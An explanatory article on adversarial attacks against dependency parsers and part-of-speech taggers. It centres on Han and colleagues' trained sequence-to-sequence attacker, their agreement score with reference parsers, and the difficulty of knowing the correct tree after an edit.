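# Attacking and defending structured prediction models with a trained sequence-to-sequence attacker

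## Parsers, taggers and adversarial examples

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of the verb and which word a phrase describes. A part-of-speech tagger has the simpler job of giving each word a category, such as noun or verb. Other language software has long used both as early steps. Both make mistakes, and some researchers look for sentences that cause them. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a second model to rewrite ordinary sentences so that a parser or tagger would get them wrong. They then retrained the parser or tagger on the rewritten sentences.

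### Predicting a whole structure

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has two possible answers, however long the review. A parser has to return a tree, and the set of possible trees depends on the sentence. If exactly one word sits at the top of the tree, three words allow nine trees and ten words allow a billion. Researchers call this kind of task structured prediction, because the output has many parts that constrain one another. Han and colleagues write it as

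ŷ = argmax over y ∈ 𝒯 of log P(y | x; Θ)

where x is the sentence, 𝒯 is the set of possible outputs and Θ stands for the model's parameters. In words, the model returns the structure to which it assigns the highest probability.

For the sentence *John made the pie in the fridge*, a tagger should return proper noun, past-tense verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. The tags depend on each other, since a noun is much more likely than a verb right after *the*. The tagger that Han and colleagues attacked therefore scores each tag against its word, adds a score for each pair of neighbouring tags, and returns the sequence with the highest total. Even with a coarse set of 17 tags, this seven-word sentence has about 410 million possible tag sequences.

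A dependency parser attaches each word to one other word, its head. In *John made the pie in the fridge*, the main verb *made* attaches to an artificial root. *John* and *pie* attach to *made* as its subject and object. The first *the* attaches to *pie*, as does *fridge*, because *in the fridge* specifies which pie. *In* and the second *the* attach to *fridge*. The result is a valid tree as long as every word has exactly one head and no chain of heads loops back on itself. Some annotation schemes instead make *in* the head of *fridge*, so whether a tree is correct depends on the scheme.

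Suppose a parser wrongly attaches *fridge* to *made*, which would mean that John did his baking in the fridge. *Language Complexity Measurement as a Noisy Zero-Shot Proxy for Evaluating LLM Performance* (2025) uses this error to explain the standard metric, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which is the percentage of words for which the parser picks the correct head. Six of the seven heads are right, so the UAS is 6/7, or about 86%. UAS ignores the type of relation, while the labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the parser to identify it correctly, for example by distinguishing a subject from an object. Neither score weights errors by importance, so the misplaced *fridge* lowers both scores by the same amount as a misplaced *the*, even though it changes the meaning of the sentence.

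### How the parser chooses a tree

The parser under attack in the main experiments, the victim or model A, comes from Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*. It is a graph-based parser: it scores every possible pairing of a head with a dependent (an arc), and the score of a tree is the sum of the scores of its arcs:

s(x, y) = Σ s(h, m), summed over all arcs (h, m) in y

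Here h is the head and m is the dependent. The parser then searches for the valid tree with the highest sum. Splitting the score this way, called arc-factored scoring, makes the search feasible. A sentence of n words needs only n² arc scores, and an efficient algorithm can use them to find the best tree without listing every tree.

The arc scores come from a neural network that reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector for each word, so that the vector reflects the word's context as well as the word. Smaller networks turn this into two shorter vectors, **a** for the word's role as a head and **d** for its role as a dependent. The score of an arc is then

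s(h, m) = **a**ₕᵀ U **d**ₘ + **a**ₕᵀ **u**

where the matrix U and the vector **u** are learned. The first term measures how well this particular dependent suits this particular head. The second measures how likely the head is to have dependents at all, which is high for verbs and low for articles. The word "biaffine" refers to this form of scoring.

Dozat and Manning use the example sentence *Casey hugged Kim*. The scores below are invented. Each row is a dependent and each column is a possible head.

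| Dependent | root | Casey | hugged | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | 2 | – | 10 | 3 |
| hugged | 8 | 9 | – | 2 |
| Kim | 1 | 4 | 9 | – |

If each word took its highest-scoring head, *Casey* would attach to *hugged* and *hugged* to *Casey*, forming a loop with nothing attached to the root. Dozat and Manning accept such output during training, but at test time they run a maximum spanning tree algorithm, which considers only valid trees. The highest-scoring tree here attaches *hugged* to the root and both names to *hugged*, and scores 8 + 10 + 9 = 27. The second-best tree attaches *Kim* to *Casey* instead and scores 8 + 10 + 4 = 22.

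The right tree leads by only five points. If an edit to the sentence took three points from the arc between *hugged* and *Kim* and added three to the arc between *Casey* and *Kim*, the wrong tree would win by 25 to 24. Because every word's vector depends on the whole sentence, changing a single word can change all the arc scores, including those of arcs that don't include that word.

Han and colleagues also needed two other parsers, models B and C, to judge the victim's output. Model B is the stack-pointer parser from *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2018). It builds the tree from the root down, choosing one child at a time, so each choice can draw on the part of the tree already built. Model C is BiST, from *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (Kiperwasser and Goldberg, 2016). It feeds the vectors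 of a few words into a small general-purpose network instead of using the biaffine formula.

BiST comes in two versions. One is graph-based, like the victim. The other is transition-based, meaning it moves through the sentence from left to right and decides at each step whether to attach a word or take in the next one. Han and colleagues don't say which version they used. This omission matters because a graph-based BiST would be more similar to the victim.

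All three parsers do well on the Penn Treebank, the hand-annotated corpus of English news text on which Han and colleagues ran their experiments. Dozat and Manning report a UAS of 95.7%, Ma and colleagues report 95.87%, and Kiperwasser and Goldberg's versions score between 93.0% and 93.9%. These scores are the percentage of words assigned the correct head. Ma and colleagues also measured accuracy on whole sentences, and their parser got every head right in only about 61% of them.

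### Attacking a parser, and retraining it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs on it, though a competent human would not. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, give the usual formal version. For a model f and an input x with correct output y, the altered input x′ is adversarial if

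f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where c measures how far the alteration goes and ε is the most that the attacker allows. The definition assumes that y is still the correct output for x′, which is usually safe for a photograph of a cat and much less so for a parse tree.

Zheng and colleagues chose edits that left the correct parse tree unchanged. In a sentence about a link between "the futures and stock markets", for example, they replaced *stock* with *exchange*, another noun that fits the same slot. The biaffine parser made four wrong attachments in the new sentence.

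How an attacker finds such a word depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's design and parameters, so they can use gradients to find which change to each word's vector would hurt the model most. In a black-box attack, they can only submit sentences and look at the output. White-box attacks normally succeed more often, as Zheng and colleagues note, but black-box attacks suit more real situations because few outsiders have a copy of someone else's model.

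The attack by Han and colleagues is black-box. Training their attacker requires the victim's parses, but the trained attacker turns a new sentence into an attack in one pass, without search or access to the victim.

The attacker itself is a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network familiar from machine translation. One half, the encoder, reads the input sentence and turns it into vectors. The other half, the decoder, writes a new sentence one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the input and the words it has written so far:

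P(x̂ | x) = Π P(x̂ₜ | x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁, x)

The attacker can change a sentence's length and word order, which is its main difference from an attack that swaps words in place. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, it turned *Market crumbled* into *The market went*, and the victim model tagged *The* as a proper noun. The tag is a real error, but the freedom to rewrite also produced a sentence that is stranger English than the original and no longer means that prices fell.

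Adversarial training is a defence against such attacks. The defender pairs each adversarial example with the structure the model should have returned, adds these pairs to the original training data and retrains the model. This is meant to stop the model from making those errors and similar ones, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary sentences.

The people who attack parsers are mostly those who build and study them. Test sentences from the same newspaper as the training sentences make a parser look better than it is, and a deliberate search for failures shows where it is weak. Zheng and colleagues argue that a robust parser should do equally well on sentences that share a structure and differ only in meaning, and they use their attack to test this. Parsing errors also affect other programs. Ma and colleagues list machine translation, information extraction and sentiment analysis among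 the applications that benefit from parsing, and Dozat and Manning warn that frequent wrong parses can badly hurt the programs that rely on them. A malicious attacker could conceivably exploit this dependence by wording a document so that the parser makes an error and an extraction system misreads who paid whom.

### Parsers and taggers in 2025 and 2026

The victim's biaffine design is still competitive. Ezquerro, Vilares and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Bracketing Encodings for Dependency Parsing as Tagging*, compared their own faster methods with a biaffine parser, which was more accurate on most of their ten treebanks. With a pretrained language model in place of the original encoder, the biaffine parser reached a LAS of 95.3% on the Penn Treebank, compared with the 94.1% Dozat and Manning reported in 2016. It got every head and label right in only about 52% of the sentences, so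 it still has many weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. *CAIT* (2026), a toolkit for parsing conversations between children and adults, also uses a biaffine parser, which scored best of those its developers compared.

Large language models can also parse, but how well depends heavily on whether they have been trained for it. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned several models to output tags, then heads, then relation labels. On a treebank of English web text, Google's small open model gemma-2-9b reached a UAS of 95.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.2%, against 93.4% for the dedicated parser UDPipe. The fine-tuned models had the best LAS in all 17 languages tested. Tagging accuracy in English was 98.6%, though Matsuda and colleagues suspect that some of the test tags were in the models' pretraining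 data.

Results are much weaker without fine-tuning. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) tested two open-weight models by prompting them on a later release of the same treebank. Both had a UAS of about 75% with instructions alone. Adding three worked examples with a similar pattern of tags raised this to 80.4% for one model and 82.1% for the other, while the supervised parser Stanza scored 90.7% under the same rules. Neither model is close to the best of late 2026, and one ran with reasoning switched off, so these numbers probably understate what prompting can now do.

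Prompted models do better on some narrower grammatical tasks. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models across nine kinds of annotation in English. One task was to sort 318 adverbial *-ing* clauses, already marked out in the text, into three types, and the best run made six mistakes. Another was to tag parts of speech, using a scheme of 139 tags, in letters written between 1690 and 1784. The letters are full of spellings like *grat* and *destress*, which tools built for modern text handle badly. The tagger that Han and colleagues attacked was tested on easier material, modern news text of the kind it was trained on, and scored 97.55% before the attack.

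## Why a small edit can change the correct structure

Replacing one word in a sentence can change its correct parse tree, whereas a positive film review usually stays positive after a one-word change. An attacker who targets a parser may therefore not know the correct tree for the altered sentence.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

The gold structure of a sentence is its correct structure, as a trained annotator would give it. An edit can change the gold structure, the model's prediction, both or neither. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of failure that can result, using image classifiers. For an image x, f(x) is the model's label and 𝒪(x) is the label that people would give. The model labels x correctly, and x* is the image after a limited change to x.

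- In a sensitivity adversarial example, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that 𝒪(x*) = 𝒪(x), so the model's new label must be wrong.
- In an invariance adversarial example, f(x*) = f(x) although 𝒪(x*) ≠ 𝒪(x). In one case, a change of 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and the models still labelled it 3.

For a parser that got the original sentence right, the possibilities are:

| | Predicted tree stays the same | Predicted tree changes |
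|---|---|---|
| Gold tree stays the same | Correct | Wrong (sensitivity) |
| Gold tree changes | Wrong (invariance) | Correct only if the two new trees match |

With only two labels, a prediction and a gold label that both change must end up the same, but with a billion possible trees, both can change and still disagree. An attacker who has only the old tree can't tell whether the new prediction matches the new gold tree. They would count every changed prediction as a success and every unchanged one as a failure, and both judgments could be wrong in the bottom row of the table.

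### One changed verb

Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with *I am a writer*, in which an attack replaces *am* with *fires*. The result is ungrammatical, but correcting it to *I fire a writer* doesn't bring back the old tree. Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, explain that the usual version of the Stanford annotation scheme treats forms of *be* as modifiers of the word that carries the content. The heads are then as follows:

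| Word | Head in *I am a writer* | Head in *I fire a writer* |
|---|---|---|
| I | writer | fire |
| am / fire | writer | root |
| a | writer | writer |
| writer | root | fire |

Three of the four heads change. If the parser analysed the new sentence perfectly, it would score a UAS of 25% against the old tree, and the attack would count as highly successful. If it returned the old tree, it would score 100% despite getting three heads wrong.

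The result depends on the annotation scheme. Zheng and colleagues used a version in which *be* is the head when a noun or adjective follows it. *Am* is then the root of the original sentence, and *I* and *writer* attach to it. All four heads stay the same after the edit. Only the label on *writer* changes, because it is now an object, and UAS doesn't measure labels. The Penn Treebank's part-of-speech tags also stay the same, since *am* and *fire* are both tagged as present-tense verbs that aren't third person singular. The same edit can therefore change the correct parse without changing the correct tags.

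### Why the gradient attack stops after one step

The standard gradient attack comes from image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

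A word can't move by a small amount, but its vector can. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long vector s and shift it by

r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

The gradient g points in the direction that makes the correct answer more probable, so the minus sign makes r point the other way. Dividing by the length of g gives r a length of ε. Miyato and colleagues used these shifts to train text classifiers, but they say the method isn't meant as a defence against an attacker, because a shifted vector doesn't correspond to any word and an outsider probably can't access the vectors.

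To get an actual sentence, Han and colleagues replace a word with the one whose vector is closest to the shifted vector. Their printed formula for the shift, r, takes the sign of the gradient first and omits the minus sign. Adding that r would make the correct tree more probable, the opposite of what they describe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that word vectors have two dimensions and *am* is at (1.0, 0.5). If g for this word is (3, −4), its length is 5, and with ε = 1 the shift is (−0.6, 0.8), which moves the vector to (0.4, 1.3). If *fire* is at (0.3, 1.5), it is only 0.22 away, while *am* is 1 away, so *fire* replaces *am*. With ε = 0.2, the vector would move only to (0.88, 0.66), where *am* is still the closest word, so the sentence would not change. The shift has to be large enough to reach another word, and that word can have a quite different grammatical role.

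For a second replacement, the attacker needs the gradient of log p(y′ | s′), where s′ holds the vectors of the new sentence and y′ is its correct tree. The treebank contains y for the original sentence, but nobody has annotated *I fire a writer*, so the attack cannot continue past the first replacement.

This is a loss because repeated steps work better. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version for images that gets better results than a single large step by taking many smaller ones, computing a new gradient at each and keeping the total change within ε. This version also relies on the label staying the same throughout.

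An attacker could still compute a second gradient using the old tree. Following it would make the old tree less probable, but if that tree is now wrong, the step might push the parser towards the right one. The attacker could also do without a correct tree by using Miyato and colleagues' second method, virtual adversarial training, which looks for the shift that most changes the model's own output probabilities. Applied to a parser, this method could find edits that change the prediction, but the attacker still wouldn't know whether the new prediction was wrong.

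### How often the gold tree changes

In *SHARP*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022) measured how often replacing words changes the correct output. They attacked the biaffine parser with the fast gradient sign method and a sentiment classifier with PWWS, a word-substitution attack built for classifiers, replacing the same proportion of words in both tasks. Annotators judged that the correct output had changed in about 80% of the parsing examples and about 20% of the sentiment examples. The two sets of altered sentences were similarly fluent and similarly close to the original wording.

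A figure as high as 80% doesn't require much change per word. Suppose a sentence has 24 words and each independently keeps its correct head with probability 0.935. The probability that the whole tree survives is

0.935²⁴ ≈ 0.20

On average only 1.6 heads change and the old tree still scores 93.5% UAS, but four in five old trees are no longer fully correct. In sentiment classification, small chances of a label changing don't compound this way because each input has only one label.

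The assumption of independence is too strong. In *I fire a writer*, three heads changed together because they all depended on the same verb. If heads always changed in groups of three, a 24-word sentence would have eight groups, and the same 6.5% chance of change would leave about 58% of trees intact (0.935⁸). Parsing errors cluster similarly. If errors were independent, the UAS of Ma and colleagues' parser would give about 36% fully correct trees at 24 words, but they measured 61%. Differences in sentence length also explain part of that gap.

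*SHARP* used different attackers for the two tasks, so some of the difference between 80% and 20% may come from the replacements and not from the task. PWWS chooses synonyms, which tend to preserve sentiment, while the gradient attack takes whatever word is closest to a shifted vector. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many examples the annotators judged or what proportion of words they replaced. Their result is good evidence that careless word replacement usually changes a parse tree somewhere, but it doesn't show that parsing is four times as sensitive as sentiment classification. Testing that would require running the same attacker on both tasks.

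More careful edits change far fewer trees. Zheng and colleagues replaced words only with others of the same part of speech. Three people trained in syntax then checked 100 altered sentences from each version of the attack. By majority vote, they judged that the structure had changed in 25% of the black-box sentences and 20% of the white-box ones. Wang and colleagues, who added further filters, found changes in 15% of 100 sentences. With samples this small, the difference between 25% and 15% could be due to chance, but both are far below 80%.

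The kind of edit probably explains this. Replacing one noun with another usually leaves the rest of the sentence attached as before, whereas a gradient attack that doesn't have to preserve part of speech can put a verb where a noun was. Even a replacement with the same part of speech can change the tree, as *am* and *fire* show. Replacing a preposition is especially risky. In *She stole the painting from the museum*, the phrase *from the museum* attaches to *stole*, but *of the museum* would attach to *painting*.

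Zheng and colleagues banned preposition swaps in their main attack but tested them separately. On the version of the parser that reads only words, the white-box attack succeeded on 87% of sentences when it changed prepositions and 37% when it changed adjectives. They scored both against the original trees and reported no human check for this experiment, so in some of the 87%, the swap may have changed the correct structure and the parser's new tree may have been right.

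### When only the prediction changes

Removing punctuation is a cleaner test of the parser's own sensitivity. In the Stanford scheme, a full stop attaches to the main word of the sentence and a comma to that word or to its left neighbour. No other word attaches to either, so removing them leaves the rest of the gold tree unchanged. Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018), in *Nightmare at test time*, removed them from a section of the Penn Treebank and ran five parsers on the result. Errors rose by between 37% and 60%. The increase was largest for the three neural parsers, including Kiperwasser and Goldberg's graph-based parser, at 50%. Søgaard and colleagues cite evidence that people read well without standard punctuation, although a comma does sometimes help a reader identify the right analysis.

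Training can remove this weakness, though it can also lower accuracy on normal text. The parser whose errors rose by 60% had a labelled attachment score of 91.8% on normal text and 86.9% without punctuation. When Søgaard and colleagues trained it to ignore full stops and commas, it scored 89.8% on both.

Spelling changes also leave the gold tree unchanged. *Syntactic Language Change in English and German* (2024) tested several parsers on German sentences with historical spellings of 23 words, and separately on sentences with simulated scanning errors. The biaffine parser, the victim in Han and colleagues' experiments, was the most stable in both tests, so it isn't an unusually fragile design.

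The arc scores show how a small change can alter a whole tree. Suppose an edit shifts every arc score by at most d. A tree for n words has n arcs, so the best tree can lose at most nd and any rival can gain at most nd:

new margin ≥ old margin − 2nd

Suppose a sentence has n words and an edit changes each arc score by at most d. If the old margin over the second-best tree is greater than 2 × n × d, the prediction can't change. A classifier that compares two scores needs a margin of only 2 × d. For a sentence of 24 words, a margin of 5 guarantees the same prediction only if no arc score changes by more than about 0.1.

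This guarantee is conservative, because arcs that two trees share can't affect the difference between their scores. If a rival differs from the best tree in k arcs, the best tree stays ahead whenever its margin is above 2kd. For *Casey hugged Kim*, where the best tree scored 27 and the runner-up 22, the general formula guarantees that the best tree stays ahead for d below 5/6, or about 0.83. But the runner-up differs in only one arc, so it can't match the best tree's score unless d reaches 2.5.

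A lower-ranked tree is the greater danger here. The tree with *Casey* at the top, *hugged* attached to *Casey* and *Kim* attached to *hugged* scores 20. It differs from the best tree in two arcs and trails it by 7, so it can win once d exceeds 7/4, or 1.75. If the edit takes 2 points from each of the best tree's two distinct arcs and adds 2 to each of the rival's, the rival wins by 24 to 23. Real edits rarely move every score in the worst direction, but a gradient attack searches for edits that come close.

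Zheng and colleagues tested how far the effects of an edit can spread. They chose two separate phrases in a sentence, each a subtree of 4 to 12 words, then changed up to three words in one and counted only new errors inside the other. One example sentence begins with *In a stock-index arbitrage sell program* and ends with *to lock in a price difference*. By editing only the opening phrase, they made the parser attach *difference* to *in* instead of *lock*.

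Of the 2,416 test sentences, 1,420 had two suitable phrases, and 1,340 had two separated by at least one word. The table shows the percentage of these sentences in which the attack broke at least one target phrase.

| Attack | Distance between phrases | Parser reads words only | Parser reads words and tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | May touch | 34.73% | 19.61% |
| Black-box | At least one word apart | 21.72% | 10.06% |
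| White-box | May touch | 40.06% | 25.35% |
| White-box | At least one word apart | 28.66% | 15.82% |

The attack could insert any word in the vocabulary, even if it made the edited phrase nonsense. Zheng and colleagues argue that a robust parser should still analyse the unedited target phrase in the same way. That is reasonable in most cases, but they didn't report having anyone check that the target phrase kept its gold structure. A sentence also counted as broken if any pair of phrases in it failed, so longer sentences gave the attack more chances. Even so, the errors spread well beyond the edited words, though less often when the phrases were further apart or the parser had part-of-speech tags.

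### When the prediction should change

A parser can also be too stable, giving the same output after an edit that changes the correct structure. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples so that the correct answer changed, then checked whether models' answers changed to match. They call the edited examples a contrast set and describe adversarial examples as almost the opposite method. The experts did not look at a model's output while editing, so that the examples would not target one model's weaknesses.

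The parsing edits used sentences in which a prepositional phrase could attach to either a verb or a noun. In *They demanded talks with local US commanders*, the phrase describes the talks, so *commanders* attaches to *talks*. In *They demanded talks with great urgency*, it describes the demanding, so *urgency* attaches to *demanded*. One annotator made 150 such edits, half changing the attachment from noun to verb and half from verb to noun. Each edit took 10 to 15 minutes, and few sentences could be changed this way and still sound natural.

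Gardner and colleagues tested a biaffine parser with word vectors from a pretrained language model. It predicted the right attachment in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. If success on the two versions had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs.

The parser was right on 97 of the 150 original sentences, 69 of the 150 edited ones, and both versions in 26 pairs. It was therefore right on exactly one version in 114 pairs, as would happen if it usually gave both versions the same attachment. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that, given *demanded talks with*, the parser tends to attach the phrase to the same word, either *demanded* or *talks*, largely regardless of what comes after *with*.

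These sentences were harder than average, since the parser got 79% of comparable attachments right across all prepositions. Gardner and colleagues checked human performance on four of their other datasets but not on parsing. Still, a parser can have a high UAS while rarely using the words that settle an ambiguity, because ambiguous attachments are a small share of all attachments.

Making a model more stable can worsen this kind of error. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was proven to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. They then made changes within that limit that altered what people saw. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images changed by an algorithm and 12% of those changed by a person. These experiments don't show the same trade-off for parsers, but the reasoning also applies to them. A defender who trains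 a parser to keep its tree after every word replacement also trains it to keep the tree when *great urgency* replaces *local US commanders*.

### Restricting the edit or estimating the tree

An attacker can deal with the unknown gold tree in two ways. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues restrict the edits so that the old tree should still hold. This lets them score the parser against a human annotation and, in a white-box attack, compute a new gradient after every replacement. But it rules out insertions, deletions and changes of word order, and their filters still let through some sentences whose structure has changed. Han and colleagues allow any rewrite and estimate the new tree from two other parsers, so the estimate can be wrong whenever those parsers are.

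Better filters can't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always matched human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Similarly, a filter that always detected correctly whether an edit had changed the tree would need most of the knowledge of a perfect parser, although checking whether a known tree still fits is easier than finding a new one among a billion.

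## Judging an attack without a correct answer

An attacker who doesn't know the correct tree for a rewritten sentence has the same problem as a software tester who doesn't know the correct output of a program. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. An oracle is anything that can decide whether an output is right. Han and colleagues use two other parsers as their oracle.

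### Differential testing

An old way to test programs without a correct answer is to compare several that do the same job. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, generated random C programs and ran each one through several compilers. If one compiler gave a different result, it might have a bug. But two compilers can differ and both be right, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. McKeeman therefore regenerated each suspicious program with extra checks and discarded it if it did something undefined, such as shifting a number by more places than it has bits. A tester then had to examine the remaining programs.

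The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites an estimate that 5% to 27% of the test oracles in deep learning libraries work by such comparison. It also links the method to N-version programming, in which engineers write several programs from one specification so that the combined system can tolerate a fault in any of them.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, carried the method over to neural networks. They start with an image to which several networks give the same label c, pick one network j at random, and alter the image to increase

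Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ Fⱼ(x)[c], summed over all networks k other than j

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The other networks should keep the label while network j abandons it. In one case, a driving network that had correctly turned left steered right, into a guardrail, when the image became slightly darker.

This objective needs a label that stays correct, so Pei and colleagues allow only changes such as different lighting or small dark patches on the lens.

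### The agreement score

Han and colleagues can't rely on a fixed answer, so they compare only the three parsers' trees for the new sentence. They count the sentence as a good adversarial example if B and C agree with each other and A differs greatly from both. The score is

s = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C)

where f compares two trees, and a higher score is meant to indicate a better attack.

Han and colleagues describe f as a measure of difference, but the formula would then give successful attacks low scores. Suppose f is the share of words to which two parsers give different heads. If B and C agree on every word and the victim, A, differs from them on every word, the score is −1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the minimum. If all three agree, the score is 0, the maximum. An attacker trained on this score would learn to write sentences that the victim parses just as the other two do.

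The formula works if f is a similarity, such as the share of words with matching heads. Zhang and colleagues use this reading in *SHARP*. In the letters used here, their version is

r = f(B, C) + (1 − f(A, B)) + (1 − f(A, C)) = s + 2

Zhang and colleagues add 2 to keep the score positive because they multiply it by other measures of quality. Adding 2 doesn't change which of two sentences scores higher.

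In the six-word sentence *Many small investors sold their shares*, the main word is *sold*, and *investors* attaches to it as the subject. Suppose B and C get this right, but A makes *investors* the main word and attaches *sold* to it, as if the sentence were a phrase meaning "investors who were sold their shares". A then gives two words the wrong head and matches B and C on the other four. The table shows the score for this case and three others.

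| Case | f(A, B) | f(A, C) | f(B, C) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parsers agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A alone is wrong on two words | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.33 |
| A alone is wrong on all six words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three parsers differ on every word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last case, a sentence that confuses every parser, scores higher than the second, in which A makes two clear errors and B and C make none.

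The reason is that the score is an average over words. A word scores 1 if B and C agree on its head and A differs, 0 if all three differ, and −1 if A agrees with at least one of the others. If all three agree on a word at first, making them all differ raises its score by 1, while making only A differ raises it by 2. An attack that makes only A differ must therefore do so on more than half the words in a sentence to score higher than one that makes all three differ on every word.

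Partial confusion also raises the score. If the three parsers give three different answers for three of the six words and agree on the rest, the score is −0.5, which is higher than the −0.67 for a single clear error by A. Garbled sentences are the easiest way to make parsers disagree, and a garbled sentence may have no correct tree. Han and colleagues also reward fluency, which discourages such sentences, but the agreement score itself does not.

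A stricter rule could count only the share of words on which B and C agree with each other but not with A. The four cases in the table would then score 0, 0.33, 1 and 0, so the attacker would get no reward for confusing all the parsers. It could still be rewarded for a sentence that B and C parse quite differently, as long as a few words meet the condition.

A still stricter rule would give a score only if B and C return exactly the same tree. Han and colleagues apply this rule later, when they select sentences for retraining. During training, it would often give no score, because B and C have a small chance of disagreeing on each word, and those chances add up over a sentence. The attacker would learn nothing from a useful sentence in which B and C differ on one unrelated word. The looser per-word rule looks like the better compromise, though Han and colleagues don't test either rule as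 a reward.

### Choosing the reference parsers

The score counts whatever parsers B and C agree on as correct, so Han and colleagues put accuracy first when choosing them. They also want B and C to work differently from each other, so that the two rarely make the same mistake. They want both to work differently from A as well, because a parser much like A will usually change its tree whenever A does.

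They tested this advice by replacing the references. In the AllSame setting, B and C are biaffine parsers like A, trained from different random starting points. In EvalSame, B and C are both stack-pointer parsers. For each setting, people with linguistic training judged the attacker's sentences and marked A's errors.

| References | Fluency (1 to 5) | Words with a wrong head | Sentences with an error |
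|---|---|---|---|
| AllSame: two biaffine parsers | 4.19 | 11.4% | 64% |
| EvalSame: two stack-pointer parsers | 3.54 | 13.6% | 62% |
| Mixed: stack-pointer and BiST | 3.84 | 18.3% | 72% |

AllSame produced the most fluent sentences and the fewest wrong heads. Han and colleagues explain that when the parsers are this similar, the agreement score stays low whatever the attacker writes, so the rewards for fluency and preserved meaning dominate its training.

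EvalSame produced the least fluent sentences, and the paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that two copies of a parser tend to agree even on strange sentences that neither parses well. Their shared guess then counts as the correct tree, so the attacker's score drops less when its sentences are disfluent.

The mixed pair did best even though BiST is about two points less accurate than the parser it replaced, which suggests that a less accurate reference parser can be useful if it makes different mistakes. But the evidence is thin. If the annotators judged 50 sentences in each setting, as they did in the main evaluation, 72%, 64% and 62% correspond to 36, 32 and 31 sentences, and differences of four or five sentences could easily be due to chance. The differences in wrong heads are clearer, although errors within a sentence are not independent.

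Han and colleagues may also have favoured the mixed pair by showing annotators the trees from B and C for reference in the main evaluation. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of such help in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five trained students annotated 360 sentences by learners of English, either starting from a person's annotation or correcting the output of one of two parsers. The two parsers had almost the same UAS (87.3% and 87.2%) against the trees that started from a person's annotation, but each scored at least four points higher against corrections of its own output.

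If the annotators saw each setting's own references, then in AllSame they saw trees from near-copies of A, which would have made them more likely to accept A's errors. With the mixed pair, they would have seen trees that the attacker had been trained to make different from A's, making them more likely to mark A wrong. Annotating the sentences without any parser's help would have avoided this problem.

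### Measuring how different two parsers are

Zhang and colleagues propose a number for the difference between two references. They run both on annotated sentences and list the words to which each gives the wrong head. If E_B and E_C are the two lists, then

diversity = 1 − |E_B ∩ E_C| / |E_B ∪ E_C|

The top of the fraction counts the words that both get wrong, and the bottom counts those that at least one gets wrong. For the stack-pointer parser (B) and BiST (C), 26 errors belonged only to B, 83 were shared and 116 belonged only to C:

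1 − 83 / (26 + 83 + 116) = 1 − 83/225 = 0.631

For two copies of the stack-pointer parser, the counts were 16, 103 and 25, which give 0.285. Both results match the formula as printed. The attack caused errors on 12.9% of words with the more diverse pair and 5.2% with the two copies, the same direction as in Han and colleagues' comparison.

The counts are inconsistent, however. The stack-pointer parser makes 26 + 83 = 109 errors in one comparison and 16 + 103 = 119 in the other. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used different sentences or retrained the parser.

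A larger problem is that the diversity measure rises when one parser is less accurate. BiST made 199 errors and the stack-pointer parser made 109, so their diversity would have been 1 − 109/199 = 0.45 even if BiST had repeated all 109. For the two copies, which made 119 and 128 errors, the same calculation gives only 0.07. Much of the gap between 0.631 and 0.285 could therefore come from BiST's lower accuracy. It is more direct to compare the share of the stack-pointer parser's errors that the other parser repeats, which is 76% for BiST and 87% for the copy. BiST is the more independent check, but by less than the diversity scores suggest.

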